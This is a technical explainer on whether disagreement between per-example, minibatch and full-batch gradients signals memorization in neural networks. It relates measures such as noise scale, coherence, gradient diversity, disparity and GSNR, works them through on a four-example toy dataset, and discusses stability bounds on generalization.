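# Disagreement between minibatch and full-batch gradients as a sign of memorization

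## Gradients, batches, memorization and shortcuts

A neural network learns through small corrections, and each training example implies a slightly different one. Gradient disagreement is the extent to which these corrections differ between examples or small batches of examples. Researchers have proposed it as a sign of memorization, because many examples should give similar corrections when a network is learning a general pattern, and unrelated corrections when it is storing examples individually. If this is right, engineers could use gradient disagreement to watch for memorization during training. It might also help them tell whether a model has learned its task or a shortcut.

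### Loss, gradient and step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An image classifier, for instance, takes in a photograph and outputs a probability for each possible label. The loss measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 means about 4.6.

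The per-example gradient points in the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on one training example fastest, and its size is the rate of that increase. Training steps go the opposite way. The full-batch gradient is the average of the per-example gradients over the whole training set, and a small enough step against it lowers the average loss.

The full-batch gradient is expensive, because every step would need a pass through all the data. Engineers therefore estimate it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, describe the standard recipe: draw a random minibatch, often of 32 to 1,024 examples, average the per-example gradients in it, and set

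new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × minibatch gradient

The learning rate controls the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Training often takes many epochs, so the network sees the same examples repeatedly.

Two minibatches contain different examples, so their gradients differ from each other and from the full-batch gradient. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenGNS* that the minibatch gradient, averaged over many random draws, equals the true gradient, and that its variance is the variance among per-example gradients divided by the batch size. A batch four times as large therefore has a quarter of the variance. The engineer chooses the batch size, so it carries no information about learning, whereas the variance among per-example gradients depends on the network, the data and the point in training. Every measure of disagreement is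 a direct or indirect attempt to estimate that per-example variance.

### What a low loss leaves open

A network can reach a low training loss without learning anything that helps it classify new images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing every training label with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, with the training settings unchanged. It scored 9.78% on new images, which is chance, compared with 85.75% when trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. When the team corrupted only some of the labels,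 the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and the error on new images rose with the share of corrupted labels.

Two networks can have the same design, training procedure and perfect training score even though only one has learned something about cats that transfers. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the result in a small table, where the training error is low in both cases and only the test error differs.

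*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the experiment shows that a network's architecture alone cannot explain why deep networks generalize, not that they fail to generalize. The explanation must also involve the data, the training process or the solution that training reaches. Gradients are a natural place to look because, in ordinary gradient descent, the examples affect the parameters only through them.

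### Three meanings of memorization

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, list seven main definitions of "memorization" and find none that the field has widely adopted. They also note that many papers use the word for ordinary learning or fitting. Three meanings matter for gradients.

The form of memorization that takes the least compute to measure is the fitting of wrong labels. A researcher gives some training examples random labels and counts how many of the wrong labels the network reproduces during training. Nothing in the other examples predicts a random label, so a network that reproduces it must have stored it. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, shuffled the labels of between 25% and 100% of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set. The network learned the correctly labelled digits faster than the corrupted ones. The count takes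 only one training run, but it requires planted noise and doesn't show which correctly labelled examples the network has stored.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a definition that covers those too:

memorization of an example = P(network gets it right, trained with it) − P(network gets it right, trained without it)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters. If networks classify a photograph correctly 95% of the time when it was in the training set and 15% of the time when it was not, the score is 0.80. If they classify it correctly 95% of the time either way, the score is zero, however low the loss. The average score over examples and possible training sets equals the expected generalization gap in accuracy.

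Applying the definition directly requires retraining without each example in turn, which means millions of runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training 2,000 networks on random 70% portions of ImageNet and comparing, for each image, the networks that were trained on it with those that were not. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to text, training 400 models per dataset and scoring the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that each model predicted correctly. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, made a version for models that generate images. They stress that overfitting is a global property of a model, while memorization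 is local, so a model can rely on one stored example where data are sparse and still generalize well where data are dense. A single number averaged over a whole training set can miss this local memorization.

For language models, the kind of memorization that matters most for privacy and copyright is word-for-word reproduction. The common test, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes, gives the model 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A match doesn't prove memorization, because some text is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compared Wikipedia passages from before a model's training cutoff with similar passages from after it. With 10-token continuations, OLMo 2 32B matched 7.54%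 of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of those it could not have seen, so ordinary predictability could account for about 24% of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. A model can also memorize text that it will hardly ever produce. By this kind of comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would produce only 12.3% of the book verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

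Researchers can plant text as well as labels. Carlini, Liu and colleagues put one sentence containing a made-up social security number into 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. The model completed the number when given its first few digits. They had stopped training when the loss on held-out text was lowest, so a model can memorize text even when it hasn't been trained for too long.

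In practice, a text can be memorized in one of these senses but not another. Among roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates in the training data, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of duplicates and the with-or-without score. When one copy is removed, the model can still learn the text from the others. Verbatim reproduction, by contrast, increases with repetition. Gradient disagreement should also be low for repeated text, since a hundred copies of a passage produce a hundred nearly identical per-example gradients, even if the model ends up reciting the passage. From here on, "memorization" without a qualifier refers to memorization in Feldman's sense, meaning how much the fit to an example depends on that example having been in the training set.

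### Why memorizing can be the right thing to do

Feldman argues that memorization can be useful on many real datasets. A dataset of bird images, for example, includes many species seen from many angles. A large share of these subgroups are rare, and the training set will contain exactly one example from many of them. Memorizing that example improves accuracy on later members of the subgroup if the subgroup is rare but not vanishingly so, but it gains nothing if the example is an outlier or mislabelled. No algorithm can tell from a single example which case it faces, so the best policy is to memorize the example either way.

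Failing to fit rare training examples can noticeably reduce accuracy. Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup, and an algorithm that fails to fit them loses around 7 percentage points of accuracy.

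Feldman and Zhang deleted the 32% of ImageNet images with high memorization scores. Accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, against 2.6 when they deleted the same number at random. The difference is modest, but if memorized images were mostly junk, deleting them should have hurt accuracy less than random deletion did. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization can also help because networks can combine the rare features they have memorized. According to the survey *SoK* (2023), memorization scores don't separate useful rare examples from worthless mislabelled ones. Even a gradient measure that detected memorization perfectly would therefore not show whether an engineer should stop it.

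### Generalizing, memorizing and taking a shortcut

Held-out data, which the network never trains on, catch a network that has merely stored its training set. They do not catch everything. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort the rules a network might learn by the tests that each one passes:

| What the network learned | Training data | New data from the same source | New data from elsewhere |
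|---|---|---|---|
| Intended solution | passes | passes | passes |
| Memorizing solution | passes | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails |

In one toy example, a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. In a real case, a pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

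You can't tell from the data alone that such a rule is wrong. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut as a model's reliance on a feature that correlates with the answer but is not relevant to solving the task as intended. Relying on the water behind a bird is therefore a shortcut if the task is to name the kind of bird, but not if the task is to classify habitats, where the water is the relevant feature.

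A single network can also show behavior from more than one row of the table. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated a problem they illustrate with cows and camels. The background (grass or sand) matches the animal in 90% of training examples and is easier to learn than the animal. When the examples had no individual quirks, the network learned the background first, then had to learn the animal to classify exceptions such as cows on sand. When the examples did have quirks, it memorized the exceptions instead, so the training loss reached zero and no pressure remained to learn the animal. On Waterbirds, a benchmark where the background is a similar shortcut for identifying the bird, ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 72.6% on the worst combination of bird and background.

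### The intuition under test

Chatterjee proposed that gradient descent generalizes when the gradients of different examples reinforce one another. Suppose a network could fit each of two examples in two equally good ways, one specific to that example and one common to both. When the gradients are added, the component along the common direction is twice as large as the component along either example-specific direction. The parameters therefore move further along the common direction, and the network comes to rely on what the examples share.

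*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates this with a linear model and four training examples. In the "real" dataset, each example has a private feature and a feature shared by all four. In the "random" dataset, only the private features carry information. The angle between any two per-example gradients is 60 degrees in the real dataset and 90 degrees in the random one. The model reaches zero training loss on both. But on the real dataset, the weight on the shared feature grows four times as fast as any private weight and finishes at 0.8, so the model predicts −0.8 for a held-out example whose correct answer is −1. On the random dataset, it predicts 0 for a held-out example, as it did before training.

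Agreement among gradients means that no single example matters much, which is the opposite of memorization as Feldman defines it. If we remove one training example whose answer is 1 from the real set and retrain, the model still predicts 0.75 for that example, because it learns the shared feature from the other three. If we remove the same example from the random set instead, the retrained model predicts 0.

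In real networks, gradients change direction throughout training. Once a network has fitted most of its examples, their gradients shrink towards zero and the few examples it hasn't fitted dominate the average. Disagreement between minibatch and full-batch gradients could then rise even in a network that is generalizing well. Shortcuts pose a different problem. If most of the cows in the training images have grass behind them, the grass is itself a shared pattern, so the gradients may agree even though the network is learning a shortcut. It is therefore unclear whether disagreement can distinguish memorization from generalization during training, and whether it can reveal a shortcut that most of the training examples support.

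## The measures and how they relate to one another

Whether gradient disagreement can reveal memorization depends partly on how one measures the disagreement. Researchers have proposed at least nine measures, some of them to speed up training rather than to study memorization. Five of the nine can be calculated from the same two numbers, so the measures vary less than their names suggest.

### The average gradient and the spread around it

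The first number is |G|², the squared length of the full-batch gradient G. It is large when the per-example gradients add up and small when they cancel. The second is the total variance of the per-example gradients: take the variance of each parameter's gradient across the examples, then add up these variances over all the parameters. The usual symbol is tr(Σ), because Σ is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients and its trace (tr) is the sum of the variances on its diagonal. Together the two numbers give the average squared length of a per-example gradient g:

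average |g|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)

This is the textbook rule that a mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance, summed over all parameters.

The gradient noise scale divides the spread by the squared length of the average:

B = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Its link to minibatches is direct. Averaging b independently drawn examples divides the variance by b, so

expected squared distance of a minibatch gradient from G = tr(Σ) / b

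The expected squared error of a minibatch gradient, divided by |G|², is B/b, where b is the batch size. When b = B, the typical error has the same length as the full-batch gradient G.

Training usually runs through a shuffled dataset without repeating examples, which makes the minibatch a slightly better estimate than independent draws would be. For a training set of n examples, the expected squared distance is then

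(tr(Σ) / b) × (n − b) / (n − 1)

The correction factor is zero when the batch is the whole training set, as it should be. For a batch of 128 images out of 50,000 it is 0.997, so the correction matters only when a batch contains a large share of the data.

### Why the noise scale exists

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed the noise scale to predict how large a batch can get before the extra examples are wasted. They approximate the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic function. A step against the gradient lowers the loss in proportion to its length, but the curvature of the loss takes some of the gain back, and it takes back more if the gradient is noisy. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the expected improvement from one step is

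improvement = largest possible improvement / (1 + B/b)

A batch of size B therefore makes half as much progress per step as a perfect gradient would. Doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per step when the batch is much smaller than B, but mostly wastes computation when it is much larger.

Strictly speaking, the B in this formula weights each direction by the curvature of the loss. It reduces to tr(Σ)/|G|² only if the curvature is the same in every direction. McCandlish and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, but they found that the two versions usually differ by a small constant factor. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, add that the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter. These objections matter for choosing a batch size, but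 the simple ratio is still a good description of how much the gradients disagree.

The derivation does not concern generalization. McCandlish and colleagues interpret a high noise scale as a sign that the data are diverse in their effect on the model, and therefore that an engineer can use more machines. Someone looking for memorization would take the same high value as a warning.

The unit of B also differs between papers, because B is a number of examples, and in language modelling an example may be a token or a whole document. Aach and colleagues give the noise scale of their language models in tokens, while Merrill and colleagues count documents of 4,096 tokens each.

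### Coherence and gradient diversity

Chatterjee and Zielinski wanted to explain why networks generalize on real data and not on random data, so they asked how much the examples help one another. A small step against the full-batch gradient lowers the average loss at a rate of |G|². Now suppose that every example could have a private copy of the network and take its own best step. The average loss would then fall at a rate equal to the average |g|². Coherence, α, is the actual rate divided by this ideal one:

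α = |G|² / average |g|² = |G|² / (|G|² + tr(Σ)) = 1 / (1 + B)

Coherence is thus the noise scale B in another form. It is 1 when all the gradients are identical (B = 0), and it approaches 0 as they cancel and B grows without limit.

In a large sample, α is tiny even when the examples help each other a good deal. If m examples have gradients at right angles to one another, so that a step on one does nothing for the rest, α is 1/m. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore multiply by the sample size:

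m-coherence = mα = m / (1 + B)

The result is roughly how many of the m examples in the sample improve after a gradient step on one of them, counting that one. It is 1 when the examples' gradients are at right angles to each other and m when they are identical. It drops below 1 when improving one example tends to make others worse.

The noise scale alone can't make this distinction. It is 4,999 for 50,000 examples with an m-coherence of 10, which is a fair amount of mutual help, and also for 5,000 examples that don't help each other at all. Interpreting B as evidence about memorization therefore requires knowing how many examples went into it.

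Coherence measured on a sample also overestimates the coherence of the population. A sample of one example, for instance, always has a coherence of 1. If all the gradients have the same length, a sample of m examples overestimates α by (1 − α)/m on average. The m-coherence is therefore about 1 even when the population's average gradient is zero, which makes 1 the natural baseline for "no agreement".

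Gradient diversity is older than coherence. Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Diversity*, defined it as the sum of the squared gradient lengths divided by the squared length of the summed gradient. For m examples, the numerator is m times the average |g|² and the denominator is m²|G|², so

gradient diversity = (1 + B) / m

Gradient diversity is the reciprocal of m-coherence. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe it as the reciprocal of coherence, which leaves out the factor m. Diversity is 1/m for identical gradients, 1 for gradients at right angles, and above 1 when the dot products between different gradients have a negative sum. *GIFT* (2026), a method for filtering training data in reinforcement learning, applies the measure to pairs of gradients that are summed into one update.

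Yin and colleagues wanted to address a practical problem in distributed training, where sharing a large batch among more machines speeds up training only to a point. They proved that large-batch training makes about as much progress per example as one-at-a-time training, as long as the batch size stays within a limit proportional to m times the diversity. That product equals 1 + B. McCandlish and colleagues started from different assumptions and arrived at almost the same number, but they found that efficiency falls gradually around it, whereas the earlier theory predicted a sharp drop.

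Yin and colleagues treat similar gradients as wasted computation, because the second of two identical gradients adds no information, while Chatterjee and Zielinski see them as the reason networks generalize. These claims are compatible, since one is about the speed of training and the other about its result, but they make diversity harder to use as a sign of memorization. Yin and colleagues list dropout among the techniques that increase diversity. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step, and engineers use it to reduce overfitting, so a rise in diversity can come from an attempt to prevent memorization.

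### Distance without a yardstick

In *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, Forouzesh and Thiran (2021) wanted a way to decide when to stop training without setting data aside. Suppose the network takes a step on one minibatch. They considered the penalty on a second minibatch, which is how much higher the network's loss is there than if it had taken the step on that minibatch instead. If the penalty is consistently large, each step teaches the network something specific to its own batch, which looks like memorization. Under some simplifying assumptions, an upper bound on this penalty grows with the distance between the two minibatch gradients. They called this distance gradient disparity.

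Each minibatch gradient has a variance of tr(Σ)/b around the same average, so for two independent batches of size b

expected squared disparity = 2 tr(Σ) / b

Disparity therefore depends on the spread of the gradients but not on |G|². Multiplying the loss by ten would multiply disparity by ten and leave the noise scale and coherence unchanged. This dependence on scale is a problem during training, because gradients tend to shrink as the loss falls. Forouzesh and Thiran compensate by rescaling the loss values within each batch before computing the distance, which doesn't affect training. They then average the distance over all pairs from five minibatches.

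### One parameter at a time

All the measures so far give one number for the whole network. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, worked with single parameters instead. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) of a parameter is

GSNR = (mean of its gradient)² / (variance of its gradient across examples)

which is 1/B computed for that parameter alone. If the ratio is high, most examples push the parameter in the same direction, and Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the parameter is picking up a real pattern. They proposed the measure to explain the small generalization gap of deep networks.

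The coherence of a single parameter is GSNR/(1 + GSNR). Chatterjee and Zielinski prove that the coherence of the whole network is a weighted average of the coherences of its parameters, or of its layers, each weighted by its share of the average squared gradient length. The network's coherence can therefore be high while one layer is fitting the examples one by one, if the other layers have larger gradients.

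### Comparing examples in pairs

The remaining measures compare gradients two at a time. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, asked what a small step on one example does to the loss on another. If the gradients are g₁ and g₂ and the step has a small size ε, then

change in loss on example 2 ≈ −ε (g₁ · g₂)

where g₁ · g₂ is the inner product (multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results). A positive inner product means that the step on the first example also helps the second. Sign stiffness is the average sign of the inner product over pairs of examples. Cosine stiffness is the average cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Fort and colleagues also average over pairs from given classes, for instance to find out whether a step on a shirt helps with other shirts or with shoes. Their aim was to diagnose generalization.

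Gradient confusion measures the worst conflict between the gradients of any two examples. Sankararaman and colleagues introduced it in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) to study how fast stochastic gradient descent converges, and they argue that low confusion along the training path makes convergence fast. Confusion is low when no two examples have gradients with a strongly negative inner product, because then a step on one example does little damage to another. In their experiments, they tracked the smallest cosine between any two gradients, so a single unusual pair can determine the result.

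Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, found fault with all of these. Cosine stiffness ignores the length of the gradients, so an example that the network has almost finished fitting counts as much as one it is still getting wrong. Gradient diversity reacts most when gradients point in nearly opposite directions, which is rare when there are millions of parameters. Diversity and confusion also ignore class labels. That matters because raising the probability of "cat" lowers the probability of "dog", so gradients from different classes can conflict even in a network that is learning well. Their own measure takes examples of one class and computes

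within-class alignment = average inner product of two different examples / (average gradient length)²

and then averages over the classes. They designed it to track generalization in networks whose starting parameters were so large that they memorized the training set.

This last measure is closely related to coherence. If all m gradients in a class have the same length, within-class alignment equals the average cosine, and both equal (m-coherence − 1)/(m − 1), with m-coherence computed on that class. The pairwise averages therefore add information only to the extent that gradients differ in length or classes differ from one another, both of which are very common in real training.

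Cost is another difference. A sample of 50,000 examples contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and cosine stiffness needs the angle for each one. Fort and colleagues used about 500 images for datasets with ten classes. Coherence, diversity and within-class alignment avoid the pairs through an identity:

sum of inner products over all pairs of different examples = |sum of gradients|² − sum of |g|²

Each pair counts twice here, once in each order. A program can keep one running total of the gradients and another of their squared lengths, without storing the individual gradients.

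### Four examples by hand

The "real" and "random" toy datasets of Chatterjee and Zielinski, which differ only in whether the four training examples share a useful feature, are small enough to compute every measure on paper. At the starting point, with all weights at zero, the per-example gradients in the real dataset are, apart from a common minus sign,

(1, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1)

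where the last entry belongs to the shared feature. Their average is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 1), with a squared length of 4 × 1/16 + 1 = 1.25. Each gradient has a squared length of 2, which leaves a total variance of 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. In the random dataset the last entry is 0 throughout. The average then has a squared length of 0.25, each gradient has a squared length of 1, and the variance is again 0.75.

| Measure | Real | Random |
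|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the average gradient, \|G\|² | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Total variance, tr(Σ) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Noise scale, B | 0.6 | 3 |
| Coherence, α | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| m-coherence | 2.5 | 1 |
| Gradient diversity | 0.4 | 1 |
| Gradient disparity between two different examples | √2 | √2 |
| GSNR of a private weight | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| GSNR of the shared weight | infinite | undefined (0/0) |
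| Cosine stiffness | 0.5 | 0 |
| Within-class alignment | 0.5 | 0 |

The m-coherence of 2.5 means that a step on one real example helps that example fully and each of the other three half as much, since 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5. In the random dataset, each example helps only itself.

Every measure that compares the spread with the average separates the two datasets. Disparity doesn't, and the reason is simple: subtracting one gradient from another removes whatever they have in common. In the real dataset, the difference between the first two gradients is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), and the shared feature has dropped out. But the shared feature is exactly what allows the model to generalize. (The formula 2 tr(Σ)/b gives a squared disparity of 1.5 here instead of 2, because two independent draws from four examples pick the same one a quarter of the time.)

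The same result holds later in training. As the model fits the data, all four gradients shrink by the same factor, so the ratio measures stay constant and disparity falls towards zero. At any given training loss, disparity is the same for both datasets. It would fall in fewer training steps on the real data, but only because the model fits those data faster. This toy model doesn't show that disparity fails in practice. It does mean that any success disparity has in real networks must come from something other than the basic contrast between shared and private features, such as wrong labels that produce unusually large gradients.

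Unlike the totals, GSNR shows that the difference between the two datasets lies entirely in the shared weight, because the private weights have a GSNR of 1/3 in both. In the real dataset, the shared weight contributes half of the squared gradient length, with a coherence of 1, and the private weights together contribute the other half, with a coherence of ¼. The weighted average is 0.625, as in the table.

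The toy data also show how much fitted examples can distort the ratio measures. Suppose the network has already fitted two of the four real examples, so their gradients are zero, while the other two gradients are unchanged. The noise scale rises from 0.6 to about 1.67 and m-coherence falls from 2.5 to 1.5, as if the examples agreed less. But the total variance falls slightly, from 0.75 to 0.625, so disagreement has decreased by the plain distance measure. Chatterjee and Zielinski prove that, in general, if only a share p of the examples still have nonzero gradients, coherence is p times the coherence of those examples.

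### Measuring them during training

In principle, all of this requires the gradient of every example, and ordinary training software never computes those separately. It computes the average over a batch directly. McCandlish and colleagues found a way around this that uses only batch gradients. The squared length of a minibatch gradient is, on average, too large by the noise it contains:

expected squared length for batch size b = |G|² + tr(Σ) / b

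Measuring the squared length at two batch sizes gives two equations with two unknowns. Call the sizes s (small) and l (large), and the measured squared lengths Qs and Ql. Subtracting one equation from the other removes |G|², and a weighted difference removes tr(Σ):

estimate of tr(Σ) = (Qs − Ql) / (1/s − 1/l)

estimate of |G|² = (l × Ql − s × Qs) / (l − s)

Dividing the first formula's result by the second's gives the noise scale. We can check both formulas on the real toy dataset. With independent draws, the expected squared gradient length is 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 for single examples and 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 for batches of three. The first formula gives (2 − 1.5)/(1 − ⅓) = 0.75 and the second gives (3 × 1.5 − 2)/2 = 1.25, which match the two terms in the single-example sum. The noise scale is therefore 0.75/1.25 = 0.6.

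Measuring the two lengths takes almost no extra computation when training runs on many processors. In data-parallel training, each processor computes the gradient of its own small batch, and the system then averages these gradients into one large-batch gradient. The software only has to record the gradients' squared lengths before and after averaging. Aach and colleagues did this by adding a hook to a standard training library. With eight processors, their large batch was eight times the size of the small one.

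A single estimate is very noisy. The formula for |G|² subtracts two numbers that may be nearly equal, so the result can be negative even though the true value never is. The ratio of two noisy estimates is also biased, even if each estimate is correct on average. McCandlish and colleagues therefore keep a separate moving average of each estimate and then divide. Merrill and colleagues compared batches of 1 and 64 documents, averaged over 4,096 batches, and set any estimate that was still negative to zero. Averaging also makes sudden changes during training show up late. The moving averages that Aach and colleagues used for their image models, for example, have an effective memory of about 200 measurements.

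Measuring the length of each example's gradient gives a steadier estimate, because each example in the batch then serves as a small batch and contributes a measurement. Gray and colleagues developed such methods in 2023 and 2024. According to Aach and colleagues, these methods require custom code for the graphics processors. The 2024 work reduces the burden by showing that, in transformers (the design behind most language models), the per-example gradients of the normalization layers are enough to predict the noise scale of the whole network.

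The choice of examples also matters. McCandlish and colleagues define their noise scale over the whole population the data come from, and Merrill and colleagues measured it on text that the model hadn't trained on, whereas memorization concerns the training examples. In practice the choice may make little difference to the trend. Fort and colleagues found that stiffness behaved much the same whether they took both examples from the training set, both from held-out data, or one from each. Forouzesh and Thiran compared disparity between two training batches with disparity between a training batch and a held-out batch, and found a correlation of 0.957 over 220 settings. But highly correlated measures can still differ in level, and one would expect a difference in level between training and held-out gradients if a network has memorized its training set.

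### Networks without per-example gradients

Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and variance over the current minibatch. The output for one photograph then depends on which other photographs are in the batch, so the per-example gradient is ill-defined.

One workaround is to replace the batch's statistics with long-run averages, as engineers do when using a trained network. Chatterjee and Zielinski tried this first, but the averages lagged behind when the network changed quickly, which greatly inflated the measured coherence. The method also leaves out part of the real gradient, the effect each example has on the others through the shared statistics.

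They switched to working backwards from minibatches. Averaging k examples divides the variance by k and leaves |G|² alone, so the noise scale of minibatch gradients is B/k. In terms of coherence,

coherence of minibatches = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Minibatch gradients therefore always look more coherent than the examples in them, except when α is 0 or 1. With a per-example coherence of 0.001 and batches of 100, the minibatch figure is about 0.09, some 90 times as high. Anyone who compares coherence across runs with different batch sizes has to correct for this. Solving for α gives the correction:

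α = coherence of minibatches / (k − (k − 1) × coherence of minibatches)

Chatterjee and Zielinski compute ordinary minibatch gradients, measure the coherence among them, and convert the result with this formula. The derivation assumes independent draws, but real minibatches don't repeat examples. To test whether this matters, they measured coherence both directly and indirectly on AlexNet, an image network without batch normalization, where direct measurement is possible. The two curves were virtually identical. The indirect method is also much faster, so it is useful even for networks whose per-example gradients are well defined.

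## What has been proved about gradient agreement and generalization

Three theorems link gradient agreement to generalization, one through coherence, one through GSNR and one through gradient disparity. All three proofs involve the total variance of the per-example gradients, and all three require that the network has not yet trained on the examples that stand in for new data. This condition limits what we can conclude from the theorems about memorization, because a network can memorize only examples it has trained on.

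### Why stable training generalizes

A training algorithm is stable if swapping one training example for another barely changes the model. Stability can be measured by training a network on n examples, replacing one example z with a new example z′ from the same source, training again, and comparing the two networks' losses on z. Chatterjee and Zielinski prove that the average difference equals the expected generalization gap. This is because the first network's loss on z is a training loss, while the second network never trained on z, so its loss on z is a loss on new data. Feldman's corresponding result for accuracy is that the average memorization score equals the expected generalization gap.

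We can check it on the "real" and "random" toy datasets, using half the squared error as the loss. On the real dataset, the model has zero training loss and misses the held-out answer by 0.2, a loss of 0.02. If we replace a training example with the held-out one and retrain, the new model misses the removed example by 0.2, so the loss is again 0.02. On the random dataset, both losses are 0.5.

These are averages over possible training sets, and *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) points out that a bound on the average gap does not guarantee a small gap for any single training set. For a guarantee of that kind, theorists often use uniform stability, which requires a single limit on how much the loss can change, for any test example and any two datasets that differ in one example. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) contrasts this with weaker notions that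 only average over datasets. Uniform stability leads more directly to guarantees for a single run, but *From Approximation to Emergence* says it can be too strong a condition for large neural networks.

No guarantee of generalization can hold for every dataset and any length of training, because networks can memorize random labels. In 2016 Hardt and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent is stable on any data if training is short and the learning rate shrinks quickly. Chatterjee and Zielinski object that such short training could not memorize random labels, so the result can't explain why the same procedure generalizes on real data and memorizes random data. They used coherence to derive a bound that depends on the data.

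### The coherence bound

For T training steps on n examples, their theorem is

|expected gap| ≤ (L² / n) × sum over steps t of [ηₜ × √(2(1 − αₜ)) × growth after step t]

growth after step t = (1 + βηₜ₊₁) × (1 + βηₜ₊₂) × … × (1 + βη_T)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate at step t and αₜ is the coherence just before that step. L is an upper limit on the length of any per-example gradient, and β limits how quickly a gradient can change as the parameters move. More examples, fewer steps and higher coherence make the bound smaller.

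The proof compares two training runs whose datasets differ in one example, which is z in one and z′ in the other. Both runs start from the same parameters and draw the same batches, so they stay identical until a batch includes the example that differs. At that step, the two minibatch gradients differ by the gradient of z minus the gradient of z′, divided by the batch size b. A given example is in the batch with probability b/n, so b cancels, and this difference pushes the two runs' parameters apart by an average of η/n times the distance between the gradients of z and z′ per step.

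Once the runs have separated, they can drift further apart even on identical batches, because they compute gradients at different points. Each step can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + βη, so coherence matters more early in training. If βη is 0.1 at every step, a separation that arises at step 1 of 100 can grow by a factor of about 12,500 by the end, while one that arises at step 90 can grow only by a factor of 2.6.

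The coherence α enters the proof late. The expected distance between the gradients of two random examples is at most √(2 tr(Σ)). The variance tr(Σ) equals (1 − α) times the average squared gradient length, and Chatterjee and Zielinski then replace this average squared length with its upper limit L². Before this replacement, the proof depends on the absolute spread of the gradients, not on their spread relative to the average gradient.

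The toy datasets show how agreement can still help. For a given training error, tr(Σ) is the same on both datasets, so swapping one example pushes the two runs apart equally hard at each step. But on the real dataset, fitting one example helps fit the others, so the training loss falls five times as fast and the pushes fade sooner. The final parameters of the two runs are 0.28 apart on the real dataset and 1.41 apart on the random one. Agreement lets the model finish fitting before the weights on private features have grown much.

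Chatterjee and Zielinski call their bound "extremely loose" and consider it useful only qualitatively. The growth factor alone can make the bound enormous, and the coherence term hardly changes unless α is close to 1. In their main experiment, α peaked at about 0.0008 on real images, which makes the term 1.4136, compared with 1.4142 for no coherence. They suspect that a tighter bound would need to use the coherence of separate layers. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, add that limits like L and β must hold everywhere in parameter space, and that no such limits are available for deep network losses.

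The proof also has a gap. Its limit on the distance between the gradients of z and z′ assumes that the network has trained on neither example. This is true of z′, but once the network has trained on z, it may have fitted it, so that the gradient of z is close to zero while the gradient of z′ is still large. Chatterjee and Zielinski present the theorem as valid for all of training, yet this step seems justified only up to the first time the network trains on z. Repairing it would put the role of coherence in doubt, though it would increase the bound only a little, because two gradients of length L can't be more than 2L apart and the proof already allows a distance of about 1.41L.

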